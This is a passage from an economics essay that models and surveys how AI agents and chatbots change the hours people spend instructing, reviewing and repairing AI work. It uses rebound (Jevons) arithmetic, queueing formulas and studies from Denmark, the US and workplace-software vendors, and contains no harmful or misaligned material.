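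New technology in medical imaging still tends to give radiologists more work. *Workload of diagnostic radiologists in the foreseeable future* (2021) examined recently published imaging research from the standpoint of a university hospital. Among studies that could directly help patients, applying the findings would increase radiologists' workload in 48% of cases and reduce it in under 5%. Studies mainly about AI were significantly associated with increased workload. These are forecasts, and many of the findings may never be used in a hospital, but they are evidence against the assumption that a new tool will save its users time.

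The standard of checking can fall as the volume rises. AuntMinnie's *Is it medical negligence to interpret an image quickly?* describes a calculation that radiologists have 0.86 seconds per image after allowing for phone calls and breaks. It also reports an argument based on that figure, that reading an image in less than a second on average is now the standard of care and so cannot be negligent. But radiologists are still expected to look at the whole scan, which limits how far they can cut their hours. Most employers who use AI agents face no such rule outside the uses that the law treats as high-risk. They can decide how much of an agent's work to read, and could cut their oversight hours sharply without having to prove that less oversight is safe, as the makers of the DC-9-80 had to.

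Agents differ most from cockpit systems in how they can be certified. The DC-9-80's guidance system did a fixed set of tasks, and engineers could count its failures per flight hour. A general-purpose agent accepts almost any request a person can put into words, and its maker may replace the underlying model within months. Its worst mistakes may also look like good work, whereas a failed instrument can often trigger a warning. Even in 1981, McLucas and colleagues urged the FAA to develop procedures for certifying software and tracking changes to it. An agent that does one narrow job, with results a computer can test, comes closer to what aviation regulators could certify.

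A doctor spends a minute requesting a scan, and a radiologist spends much longer reading the result. The systematic review *Impact and effect of imaging referral guidelines on patients and radiology services* found that guidelines on when to order scans reduced referrals in seven studies and made no significant difference in three. Payment also affects how much people order, and radiology practices had their own reason to accept more work, because fees per exam were falling and they had to read more exams to keep up their income.

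The person who gives an agent a task is not always the only one who checks the result. A developer who hands over a bug and reviews the fix alone spends their own time on both, and so has a reason to delegate less when reviews take too long. Where a colleague must approve the fix, as in the Copilot example, the colleague spends time on work they did not ask for. An employer pays both salaries, but it may not notice that work has shifted to the colleague if it records only the number of fixes.

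On these conditions, AI agents today look more like medical scanners than cockpit automation. The main exception is that employers are freer than radiologists to lower the standard of checking. The scanner comparison suggests that total review hours will rise where firms insist on reviewing all the work. Elsewhere, hours could stay level or fall while more work goes unread.

### The savings nobody retells

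People tend to cite historical cases with surprising outcomes. The essayist David Oks calls the teller story "a minor parable of the economics profession" and lists prominent economists and bloggers who have repeated it. Cases where a machine replaced workers, as everyone expected, are less interesting to retell. Bessen himself gives one sentence to two such cases, in which desktop publishing left fewer typographers and automated phone systems left fewer switchboard operators. He adds that the numbers of graphic designers and receptionists grew, but the original jobs still shrank. People can also overlook savings in cases where work grew. At the Dutch hospital where on-call work quadrupled, for example, the number of X-rays fell.

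The conclusion also depends on which dates are chosen. The history of bank tellers seems to refute predictions of job losses if it stops in 2004, but much less so if it continues to the branch closures of 2020. Similarly, American housework looks stable in 1965 but much lighter in 1975. The fifteen years of growth in medical scans may also turn out to be an early phase.

Bessen looks at all major groups of occupations, which gives some protection against hand-picked cases. In the three groups that used computers most, jobs grew faster than the labour force as a whole over three decades, and only manufacturing had a net loss. But the number of jobs in a group is weak evidence of how many hours its members spent checking a machine's work. Measuring that would require a list of the technologies that workplaces adopted in some period, including the forgettable ones, with the hours of checking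 before and after each. Without such a list, the four cases can help explain why oversight grows or shrinks, but they can't show how likely it is to grow with the next technology.

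## If agents make work cheaper, how much more is there to review?

Radiologists' workload grew partly because doctors wanted far more images once images became easy to make. Economists call this rebound. When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it, and the extra use offsets part or all of the saving. For example, a driver who buys a car that burns half as much fuel per mile will halve their fuel use if they drive the same distance as before. If they drive 50% further, their fuel use falls by only a quarter, so rebound cancels half of the saving. If they drive three times as far, they use more fuel than they did with the old car.

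That last outcome is the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that England's coal consumption had soared after James Watt designed a steam engine that needed less coal. Steam power became cheaper, and people found so many new uses for it that they burned more coal overall. This does not happen with every good. American farmers learned to grow much more food per hour of work, but people did not want to eat much more, and farming's share of employment fell from 40% in 1900 to less than 2% in 2024.

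Coal and food differ in their elasticity of demand (ε), the percentage by which the quantity people want rises when the cost falls by one percent.

### A model of one team

Let Q be the number of tasks a team completes in a week and c the human hours that each task takes, including its review. Q0 and c0 are the same quantities before the team had agents. Then

Q = Q0 × (c/c0)^(−ε)

If ε is 0, the team wants the same number of tasks whatever they cost. If ε is 1, halving the cost doubles the number of tasks, and if ε is 2, halving the cost quadruples it.

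Before agents, a task takes this team 8 hours to do and 1 hour to review. The team completes 10 tasks a week, for a total of 90 hours, 10 of them spent on review. With an agent, writing the instructions takes half an hour and review takes an hour and a half, longer than before because no colleague can explain the choices in the code. Each task now takes 2 hours of human work instead of 9.

| | Before agents | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
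|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per week | 10 | 21 | 45 | 95 |
| Review hours | 10 | 32 | 67.5 | 143 |
| All human hours | 90 | 42 | 90 | 191 |
| Share of the expected saving that rebound cancels | – | 32% | 100% | 244% |

Total human work falls if ε is below 1, stays the same if ε is exactly 1, and rises if ε is above 1. Review hours rise in all three cases. At ε = 0.5, the team works less than half as many hours as before but spends three quarters of them reviewing, up from a ninth.

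Longer reviews account for some of this growth. Even if the team ordered no extra work, its review hours would rise from 10 to 15. But if each review still took one hour, the team would spend 24 hours a week on reviews at ε = 0.5.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described something like the middle case at a press briefing. According to Fortune (2026), he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", and each person gets about ten times as much done. In the model, this happens only if ε is 1. If ε is 0.5, a team whose tasks took a tenth of the time would produce about three times as much in about a third of the hours.

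The model assumes that someone reviews every task and that no work needs repair, and it leaves out the price of running the agent. If that price equalled one hour's pay, each task would cost the team the equivalent of 3 hours' pay instead of 2. At ε = 1, the team would then order 30 tasks and spend 45 hours reviewing them. But rebound would be stronger if the people ordering the work left the reviewing to somebody else and ignored the time it took.

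Assuming a constant elasticity is also risky when costs fall by more than three quarters. A team with 30 jobs on its waiting list may want all 30 done as soon as they become cheap, then struggle to think of more.

### When faster reviews save time

A team that spends too long on reviews will look for ways to shorten them, but shorter reviews make each task cheaper, which attracts more orders.

With v again standing for the hours one review takes, total review hours are v × Q. If v falls by 1%, review hours fall by 1% as long as Q does not change. But review is only part of the human cost of a task. The whole cost falls by v/c percent, and Q rises by ε times that. Total review hours therefore fall only if

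ε × (v/c) < 1

A slightly faster review saves time overall only if the elasticity of demand (ε) multiplied by review's share of the human hours is below 1. In the example, review takes 1.5 of the 2 hours, or 75%, so ε must be below about 1.33.

A bigger improvement changes the share itself. Say that a better display of the agent's changes halves the review to 45 minutes:

| Elasticity | Weekly review hours at 1.5 hours each | Weekly review hours at 0.75 hours each |
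|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 20 |
| 1 | 67.5 | 54 |
| 1.5 | 143 | 145 |
| 2 | 304 | 389 |

At ε = 2 the team reviews for 85 hours more each week, although it also completes more than 500 tasks instead of about 200. At ε = 1.5 weekly review hours end up close to where they started. They rise slowly to 147 as the review shrinks from 90 minutes to 60, then start to fall, because instructing the agent now takes up so much of the human time per task that shortening the review no longer reduces that time much. A team in this position could invest in faster reviewing for some time before its weekly review hours began to fall.

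In the model, total review time returns to the 10 hours a week that the team spent before it had agents only if each task takes no more than about 18 minutes to review when ε is 0.5, under 4 minutes when ε is 1, and under 1 minute when ε is 1.5. Someone can check a changed date format in four minutes, but probably not a new checkout page.

If checking gets cheaper, people may also check each task more often. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) applies the Jevons paradox to evaluation by machines and hypothesises that organisations might begin to check intermediate steps as well as final results, check continuously instead of periodically, or use several evaluators instead of one. But an organisation that sees little value in extra checks will not run them, and routine checks could become plentiful while difficult ones stay scarce. That last possibility matters most for human reviewers because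 difficult checks are the most likely to need them.

### How elastic is demand?

The most relevant published estimates concern demand for AI models themselves. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied sales of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for. Most of their data came from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models, often with several companies selling the same one. They measured how each company's sales of a given model changed as its price changed from day to day, and estimated an elasticity just above 1.

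Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity above 1 but conclude that a Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run. Some of the customers who respond to a price cut have switched from another seller without increasing their total use, so the elasticity for the market as a whole should be lower. The researchers call the estimate preliminary because they could not fully separate the effect of prices on demand from the effect of demand on prices.

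*State of AI* (2026), which analyses 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, also describes overall demand as inelastic, meaning that ε is below 1. The exceptions were some very cheap models, whose total use rose sharply as developers built them into many applications. Both studies use data from the same marketplace, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used independent data.

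*Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects a similar range of estimates for cloud services, where customers rent computers by the hour. The oldest, for Amazon's service in 2013, is 1.2. Newer studies put the average between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of machines, and one puts it at about 0.5.

All of these figures measure how customers respond to the price of computing, but the model depends on how they respond to the full cost of a finished, reviewed task. If computing makes up a fifth of that cost and people's time the rest, halving the price of tokens lowers the full cost by only a tenth. Customers might then buy few extra tokens, even if they would order many more tasks once the human part became cheaper. The figures may therefore be too low to use in the model.

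They also capture only short-run responses, and people need time to think of new uses. According to Demirer and colleagues, prices for models as good as the best of 2023 had fallen to about a thousandth of their original level by late 2025. But the average price paid per token had stayed about the same, because customers moved to better models. Some of the benefit of falling prices therefore went into better work instead of more work.

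There is reason to expect strong growth in demand for software. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) points out that cheap development makes it worthwhile to write a program for one person, or for a situation that will last a week. It leaves open the empirical question of whether total demand will grow more than costs fall. Demand for other office work may respond less to lower costs. A company that sells one factory, for example, needs one contract for the sale, however cheap contracts become. An earlier article in Fortune (2026) raises the question of whether anyone has a large unmet need for legal memos, financial models and consulting presentations, or whether AI will let fewer people produce the same number. It gives the example of accounting software, which eliminated many bookkeeping jobs even as the accounting industry grew.

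An elasticity between 0.5 and 1.5 therefore seems a reasonable guess for many kinds of work, with software towards the top of the range. Within this range, total human work could rise or fall, but time spent on review grows unless each review becomes far shorter than it was before agents.

### Why queues lengthen before reviewers run out of time

Weekly totals hide how long work waits for a reviewer. Consider a reviewer who can clear 10 items a day on average. Items arrive at random moments, and some take much longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, the average turnaround, from an item's arrival to the end of its review, is

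1 ÷ (10 − arrivals per day)

With 8 arrivals a day, the average turnaround is half a day. With 9.5, it is two days, so 19% more work quadruples the average turnaround. Above 10, the backlog grows without limit. Delays build up even when the reviewer has enough time on average, because idle time on a quiet day can't be saved for a busy one. A manager who fills a reviewer's week to 95% to avoid wasting expensive time will get long delays.

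Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, extend this reasoning to work that AI drafts and people check. Their formula for the average wait before a person starts on an item has three factors:

wait = u/(1 − u) × (1 + d)/2 × m

Here u is the share of the reviewer's time that the work takes up, m is the average human time per item, and d measures how much that time varies between items, calculated as the variance divided by the square of the average. In the example above, d is 1. With 8 arrivals a day, u is 0.8 and m is 0.1 days, so an item waits 0.4 days on average and then takes an average of 0.1 days to review.

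AI drafts can lower m while raising d. Most drafts need only a quick check, but occasionally a fault slips through and takes hours to repair later. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes about an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, it takes half an hour to review, but 15% of tasks come back later for repairs. This brings the average down to 51 minutes but raises d from 0.10 to 1.25. If one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for the manual team and 42 minutes for the team with AI. Once the manual team is busy more than about 76% of the time, AI shortens the wait, because saving time on each task matters more when a team has little time to spare.

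This effect is small in their example. A task waits 9 minutes longer in the queue, but the work itself takes 9 minutes less. By their formula, total turnaround with AI is never more than about 1% longer than without it. Variability would cause longer delays in a team whose rare repairs took days.

Their condition for rescuing an overloaded team is that reviewing a draft, plus the average repair time, must take less human time than doing the task by hand, and the team must hand enough of its tasks to the AI. A draft that appears in seconds doesn't shorten the queue if a one-hour task still takes an hour to check. For example, a team with 40 hours a week and 44 one-hour tasks cannot keep up. If review and repair take 51 minutes per task, handing every task to the AI would cut the load to about 37 hours. To get below 40, the team must hand over at least 61% of its tasks.

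Bartolucci and Vivo hold the number of incoming tasks fixed, but rebound would increase it. With AI, this team can handle only 47 tasks a week, 7% more than it received at the start. If demand has an elasticity of 1, the 15% cut in time per task raises the number of incoming tasks to about 52 a week. The load then returns to 44 hours, and the team is as far behind as before.

A long review queue also discourages requests. People who wait two weeks for a fix may stop asking for small ones. The volume of work could then settle at whatever the reviewers can handle, with their hours full and much of the demand unmet. Reviewers can also shorten the queue by reading less, which keeps their hours down but lets more errors through.

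### Must people fall behind?

The theory of Catalini and colleagues, in which agents' work outgrows people's ability to check it, rests on two costs for every task. A simplified version looks like this:

cost to automate = i/K

cost to verify = w × t/S

The cost of automating a task depends on how hard it is to automate, i, which runs from 0 to 1, and on computing power and accumulated knowledge, K. The cost of verifying the result depends on an expert's wage, w, and experience, S, and on how long it takes to find out whether the result was right, t. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, and a bad investment only after years. A firm gives a task to an agent if automating it costs less than a worker's wage. It pays someone to verify the result only if that costs less than its budget for checking, B.

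These two tests sort all work into four groups. Agents do some tasks that people can afford to verify and others that they cannot. The same split applies to the tasks people keep because they are too expensive to automate. The danger comes from tasks that agents do cheaply and nobody can afford to check.

More computing lowers the cost of automating every task but leaves the cost of verifying it unchanged. If the wage is 1, agents are cheaper for half of all tasks when K is 0.5 and for all tasks when K reaches 1. If firms can afford to verify 40% of all tasks, and agents already do those tasks when K is 0.5, the share that agents do unchecked rises from 10% to 60%. The theory's term for the difference between what agents can do and what people can verify is the Measurability Gap. MIT Sloan, the business school where Catalini works, describes the cost of automation as "nosediving" and human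 verification as a "stubborn plateau".

The cost to verify may even rise. People gain experience by working and lose it over time, so their experience, S, settles at a level proportional to how much practice they get. If agents do half of the work that beginners used to learn from, experience eventually halves and verification costs twice as much, unless people practise in another way, such as in simulations. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop, because the juniors whom firms no longer hire would have become the next senior reviewers.

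Under the theory, review hours can level off while unchecked work piles up, because firms skip any check that costs more than B. In the model of one team, hours keep climbing because somebody checks every task.

Much depends on the premise that human capacity to verify is nearly fixed, but there are several reasons to doubt it. Agents free up hours that people can spend on checking. In the model of one team at ε = 1, review grows almost sevenfold without anyone working longer, as long as the employer keeps the staff and they know enough to review. At ε = 1.5, the freed hours are not enough, and the work would need more than twice the staff.

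The theory leaves room for people to catch up. Catalini and his coauthors recommend better tools and faster training, which would reduce t and raise S. In an interview for Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini also calls for rules that make firms pay for the harm that unchecked work causes, which would raise B. The plateau therefore describes what happens if nobody takes these steps.

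Catalini and colleagues' definition of verification also makes the premise hard to disprove. Once a machine can perform a check, such as running a test on code, they count it as automated work. Human verification is then whatever machines cannot yet check, so it looks slow and expensive even while the total amount shrinks.

Their cost to verify doesn't measure working time either. If an investor takes ten minutes to approve a deal that could fail in five years, the cost in the theory is very high, because t is five years, but the approval adds only ten minutes to the oversight workload. The Measurability Gap could therefore become much wider without adding many hours of review.

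The paper also doesn't estimate its two curves from data. Its diagrams use values that Catalini and colleagues chose to illustrate the argument, so they show how a gap could open but not how fast one is opening. The paper does cite outside evidence, including a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. That fall fits the Missing Junior Loop, but it doesn't measure how quickly or how well experienced people review.

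Restrepo (2025) assumes nearly the opposite. In his account of an economy with artificial general intelligence, computers can perform all economically valuable work, and they eventually take over every task that growth depends on. If that includes verification, people may still check machines, but their checking will not limit growth. Catalini and colleagues reject this view because they expect verification to remain the bottleneck. The disagreement concerns the distant future, and theory alone cannot settle it. Catalini and colleagues' premise is stronger for the next few years, because a firm can rent more computing power in an afternoon but needs years to train a senior reviewer.

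## Have people who use AI at work ended up with less to do?

In economic theory, cheaper output can shorten or lengthen working hours. The strongest evidence so far comes from Denmark, where office workers who took up AI chatbots saw no measurable change in their hours over two years, compared with similar workers who did not. Many users said chatbots saved them time, and most users put that time into other work.

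### The Danish records

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, studied workers in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to help, including accountants, journalists, office clerks, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered their survey in late 2024. The researchers linked each person's answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation through Denmark's statistics office, so their results on hours do not rely on workers' memories.

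Humlum and Vestergaard measured how much users' and non-users' pay and hours had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, then subtracted the non-users' change from the users' change. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes any steady gap that already existed between the groups. Simply comparing their pay would have been misleading, because users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, and that gap existed before ChatGPT came out.

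The average effect on both pay and hours was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 2%. For hours, that is about 45 minutes of Denmark's standard 37-hour week. The result was the same for daily chatbot users and for people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day. Employers who encouraged chatbot use did not cut or expand their staff any more than other employers did.

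This kind of comparison cannot detect a change that affects users and non-users equally, such as if chatbots had made everyone in an office busier. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such an effect in whole occupations and found that the 11 they studied consistently accounted for 20% of all hours worked in Denmark. The official records may also miss unpaid work in the evenings.

A more serious limit is that the records end in December 2024 and the survey asked about chatbots, not agents. An agent that works alone for an hour might save far more time than a chatbot, or need far more checking.

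### Where the saved time went

Among the Danish users, 85% said they used the time they saved for other tasks at work. About 30% said they spent more time on the same task, perhaps polishing a draft, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. The answers overlap because one person can do several of these things. These results are unsurprising for people with a fixed working week, who usually can't go home when they finish early.

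Some of that other work was new. At workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, 12% of users said AI had given them extra work. About 5% were doing more of the same tasks, and 8% had taken on new ones. Where the employer encouraged chatbots, paid for them or trained people to use them, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks.

Humlum and Vestergaard asked these people to describe their new tasks. Of the tasks that involved AI, 35% were quality review or ethics and compliance. Another 42% involved producing content with AI, and most of the rest involved fitting chatbots into the workplace, such as writing rules for their use.

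These percentages suggest that few people gained a new oversight task. If 17% of users had new tasks, and about a third of those tasks were review or compliance, around 6% of users would have gained one, even at workplaces that promoted chatbots. This estimate is rough because it treats a share of tasks as a share of people. It is also a poor measure of how much checking people did, since someone who reads through a chatbot's draft before sending it may consider that part of writing a letter and not report it as a new task.

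Chatbots also created new work for people who had never used them. About 4% of these people reported new work, rising to 10% among teachers. The teachers mostly had to monitor and respond to their students' use of AI, such as by checking whether a chatbot wrote an essay. Because they didn't use chatbots themselves, they saved no time to make up for the extra work.

Employers can also fill the saved time by asking for more work. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in summer 2026. Among workers who said that almost everyone at their workplace used AI, 66% said their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available, compared with 25% of those who said only a few people used it. AI may not have caused the whole difference, because demanding employers may also be the ones who push AI hardest. The sample also came from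 a non-random online panel.

In *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the economist Alexander Bick says he thinks some workers can use the time AI saves to ease up for now, because their employers may not know how much time it saves. Once employers notice, he expects them to ask for more output.

A poll paid for by Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, found less change than the Danish survey. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) reports that 46% of the AI users polled said they were expected to handle more, but only 26% said they put saved time into additional tasks. The wording probably accounts for much of the gap between that 26% and the Danish survey's 85%, because a person who uses a spare hour to catch up on existing work has moved time to another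 task without taking on an additional one.

### Longer days in exposed occupations

American time diaries point towards longer hours. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used a national survey in which each person accounts for one whole day in 15-minute intervals. They ranked occupations by how much of the work ChatGPT could in principle help with, then tested whether hours rose more in the higher-ranked occupations between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. Compared with workers a quarter of the way up the ranking, workers three quarters of the way up gained 3.75 hours of work a week and lost about as much leisure.

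That is more than a tenth of the average working week in their sample, and about five times the largest effect consistent with the Danish records. The two studies may conflict partly because they counted hours differently. A diary can include an email that someone answers at ten at night, which an official record of paid hours probably leaves out.

Jiang and colleagues knew how exposed each person's occupation was to AI, but not whether that person had ever used a chatbot. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) compares exposure scores with what nearly 14,000 American workers reported about their own use. Some scores explain roughly half of the variation in use between occupations, but they poorly predict which individuals use AI. One measure predicted that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use it, but 17% did. Laundry and dry-cleaning workers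 used it about twice as much as common measures predicted.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Even in August 2024, only a third of American workers used generative AI at work. Suppose that in 2023 the share of users was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupations than in the less exposed ones, a generous assumption. If only users worked longer, each of them would have had to add 12.5 hours a week (3.75 ÷ 0.3). Something else probably changed in those occupations between 2022 and 2023, unless AI also lengthened the hours of people who didn't use it.

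Jiang and colleagues found a smaller effect over a longer period. In their data from 2004 to 2023, workers in occupations more exposed to AI worked 2.25 hours a week longer. They measured exposure by comparing job descriptions with AI patents. The estimate fell by about half when they compared each occupation only with itself over time. Nearly all of those years came before ChatGPT, so this is mostly evidence about older kinds of AI.

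One of their explanations is that AI makes it easier for employers to monitor staff. When the pandemic sent people home in 2020, hours rose more in remote-friendly jobs with greater exposure to AI monitoring tools. If that is right, some of the increase in working hours came from AI monitoring and had nothing to do with workers having to oversee AI.

### Eight months at one company

Statistics like these don't show how extra work arises during an ordinary day. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the business school at the University of California, Berkeley, studied this at an American technology company with 200 employees. Ye spent eight months watching people work, going to their meetings and talking to them, and held more than 40 longer interviews. She told Laura Counts, who writes for the school, that work had intensified in three ways.

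People took on a wider range of tasks, including some that a colleague used to do and some that nobody would have attempted. They worked during what used to be breaks, sending a prompt over lunch, just before a meeting or in the evening when an idea came to them. They also kept several jobs going at once, leaving AI to run in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting, and some ran several agents at the same time.

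Each of these could add to the oversight workload. People who take on a wider range of tasks have more AI work to check, and those running several agents have to keep returning to each one. Little of this would appear in official records of hours, because people don't usually record a prompt sent over lunch as overtime.

Employees often did all this without being asked. Ye describes a cycle in which people who can do more produce more, others come to expect that output, and the extra effort becomes normal. She was struck that people spoke of momentum when they described a single session with AI, but of feeling busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole.

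The study had no comparison group, so something other than AI may explain some or all of the company's extra work in those eight months. A technology company that gives its staff broad access to AI is also not a typical employer. The study is better evidence of how AI can add work than of how often it does.

### The savings that people report

Surveys of time savings give a more hopeful picture. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming have surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans every quarter since late 2024. People who used generative AI for work in the past week estimate how many more hours the same work would have taken without it, and non-users are counted as saving nothing. By this measure, AI saved 1.4% of all working hours at the end of 2024 and 2.2% in the spring of 2026.

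The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports from the same survey that, in the spring of 2026, 39% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, and workers used it during 6.3% of all working hours. Simple division then gives a saving of about 5.5% of each user's time, or just over two hours in a 40-hour week, and about 20 minutes for every hour spent working with AI.

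The saving per user has hardly changed from the 5.4% found in an earlier round of the survey, so most of the growth in total savings came from new users. Newer models may still be better at saving time. People who start late may use AI less, which would hold the average down even if experienced users were saving more each year.

These savings are compatible with the Danish result, because someone who saves two hours and fills them with new tasks will truthfully report the saving but still work the same hours. To answer the question, people also have to judge how long a task would have taken without AI, which gets harder the longer they go without doing it by hand.

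The time savings are also uneven, which averages don't show. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 9% of workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. More than half of workers did not use AI regularly.

The clearest sign that AI leads to more leisure comes from people's homes. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) analysed browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. They sorted websites into leisure and productive uses, such as education, research and job hunting. Households that took up ChatGPT mostly used it alongside productive tasks. They spent the same amount of time on those tasks as before, but their leisure browsing rose.

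Households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others in many ways, and a person who has just lost a job might start spending more time on both ChatGPT and job sites. To account for this, Blank and colleagues used each household's browsing in 2021 to predict how useful ChatGPT would be to it, then used that prediction to estimate the effect of adopting ChatGPT. By this estimate, adoption raised the share of browsing time spent on leisure by about 30 percentage points. They calculate that households became roughly twice as efficient at productive online tasks.

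The calculation depends on a model of how households divide their time, because nobody recorded how much they got done. If productive browsing took as long as before, the extra leisure browsing must have replaced something the researchers did not observe, such as television or time on a phone. The estimated rise in leisure browsing is also surprisingly large, at more than fourfold when converted from the paper's logarithms.

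Still, there is a good reason why saved time might turn into leisure at home but more work at the office. Someone who plans a holiday faster with ChatGPT can spend the spare hour as they like, whereas an employee is usually paid for that hour and expected to work it.

### Figures from companies that sell AI and monitoring tools

*The hidden work of making AI usable*, a survey by Glean, which sells an AI platform for workplaces, gives a rare estimate of how long people spend overseeing AI tools. The 6,000 computer-based workers surveyed in the United States, Britain and Australia said that AI automation saved them about 11 hours a week, but that they spent 6.4 hours a week making AI usable. That included 2.3 hours giving it context, 2.2 hours supervising its output and 1.7 hours debugging its mistakes, three tasks that roughly correspond to instructing, reviewing and repairing.

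Glean has an interest in the answer, because it sells the kind of AI tool that already has access to a company's information. The figures also look high. Respondents said minding AI took 37% of their time with it, which implies they spent about 17 hours a week with AI in total. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, the average user spent about 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week working with AI for any purpose. Glean chose people who work mainly on computers, who would use AI more, but people's estimates of their usual hours are also unreliable, as the housework studies showed.

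In *The AI Cleanup Crew Is Getting Tired*, Eberly reports that 75% of the workers in Glean's survey said AI made them more productive, but only 13% said their organisation was performing significantly better because of it. Time spent minding AI may explain the gap, but workers may also be poor judges of how an entire organisation is doing.

BCG (2026), a consulting firm that advises companies on reorganising work around AI, surveyed 11,749 workers in 14 markets, and 47% said they spent more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself. But Altemus (2026), using computer records, reports in *What 443M Hours of Work Data Tells Us About AI Adoption* that 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or under half an hour of a 40-hour week. Those records stop at the end of 2025, and they may miss time that people spend checking AI's work in another program.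 Even so, it is hard to see how both figures could describe ordinary office workers.

Altemus works for ActivTrak, which sells software that records what employees do on their computers and has begun selling ways to measure the effect of AI. ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026) compares the activity of 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Time spent on email rose by 104% and time on chat and messaging by 145%. Every category of work the company measured rose by at least 27%.

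Those increases are too large to take at face value. If the categories covered a whole seven-hour day, a 27% rise in each would add nearly two hours. Yet across all the employees in the company's data, the average workday became 2% shorter, at 8 hours and 44 minutes. People may have spent only a few minutes a day on some of the categories to begin with, or they may have started using AI when they moved into a busier role. Periods of uninterrupted focus fell by 9% among AI users and hardly changed among non-users, but the release doesn't compare the two groups on email or chat.

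ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026) compares AI users with non-users. Between April and September 2026, AI users at 467 companies had average workdays of 8.4 to 9.1 hours, while non-users had 7.6, according to PCWPlus' Hungarian news article *Egy tanulmány szerint több időt tölt munkával, aki rendszeresen AI-t használ*. ActivTrak (2025) had put the gap at only eight minutes.

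The change between the two reports may reflect who uses AI, so it does not show that AI added more than an hour to the working day. AI users may have worked longer days before they adopted it, just as the Danish users were better paid than non-users before chatbots existed. As AI spreads, the people who still do not use it also become a smaller and more unusual group. If many of them work short hours or in jobs with little computer work, the gap in hours between users and non-users will widen even if nobody's day changes.

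### When is a check finished?

People may also spend saved time on checking because checking, unlike writing, has no obvious end. Someone checking a report can confirm the figures, then read the sources behind them, then look for omissions, and after each round still not know whether an error remains.

In principle, a person should keep checking for as long as another round is worth more than the time it takes. Suppose that an AI-written report has a 20% chance of containing a serious error, that each round of checking takes 15 minutes and has an even chance of catching the error if there is one, and that 15 minutes of the checker's time costs $10. The value of the next round is then

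chance that an error remains × 0.5 × cost of the error

The chance that an error remains falls each time a round finds nothing, so each further round is worth less:

| Round of checking | Value if the error would cost $500 | Value if the error would cost $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $500 |
| 2 | $28 | $278 |
| 3 | $15 | $147 |
| 4 | $8 | $76 |
| 5 | $4 | $38 |
| 6 | $2 | $19 |
| 7 | $1 | $9.70 |

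The checker should stop after three clean rounds (45 minutes) if the error would cost $500, and after six (90 minutes) if it would cost $5,000. In practice, a person who misses an error once is likely to miss it again for the same reason, so repeating the same check is worth less than the table implies, and a different kind of check or a second person may be worth more.

Few people know any of these numbers for the work they are checking. They stop when the deadline comes, when they get tired or when they have done what colleagues usually do. The families in Mokyr's account of housework were in a similar position. Workers may check for twice as long just after hearing about a colleague's embarrassing AI mistake, or hardly at all after seeing fifty good reports in a row.

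What employers measure can also affect when workers stop checking AI's work. In Glean's survey, 41% of workers said they sometimes delivered AI-made work that they could not explain. At organisations that measured only productivity, 74% admitted to at least one careless use of AI, compared with 64% at organisations that also measured quality. The gap is modest, and organisations that measure quality may hire more careful people, but it is consistent with workers checking for longer when they expect someone to assess the quality of their work.

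### Oversight inside an unchanged week

Total working hours can stay the same while oversight takes over most of them, as in the earlier model of one team when the elasticity of demand is 1. Records like Denmark's would not show that change. Longer hours would not prove that oversight had grown either, because people might spend the extra time on work that doesn't involve AI.

Most of the evidence also concerns chatbots or AI in general, and agents have spread since researchers collected much of it. In BCG's survey, 30% of respondents said agents were already part of how their organisation worked, up from 13% a year earlier. A person who asks a chatbot for a paragraph reads the answer as it arrives, but after leaving an agent to work for an hour, they come back to a finished product and have to reconstruct what it did.

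To measure the oversight workload, researchers would have to time instructing, watching, reviewing and repairing separately. They would need these timings for the same people before and after they started using agents, and for similar people who did not use them. Glean separated some of these activities, but it relied on people's estimates and had no earlier figures for comparison. Software teams come closest to having the necessary records, because their tools log each proposed change, who approved it and when.

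## What has happened to code review since coding agents arrived?

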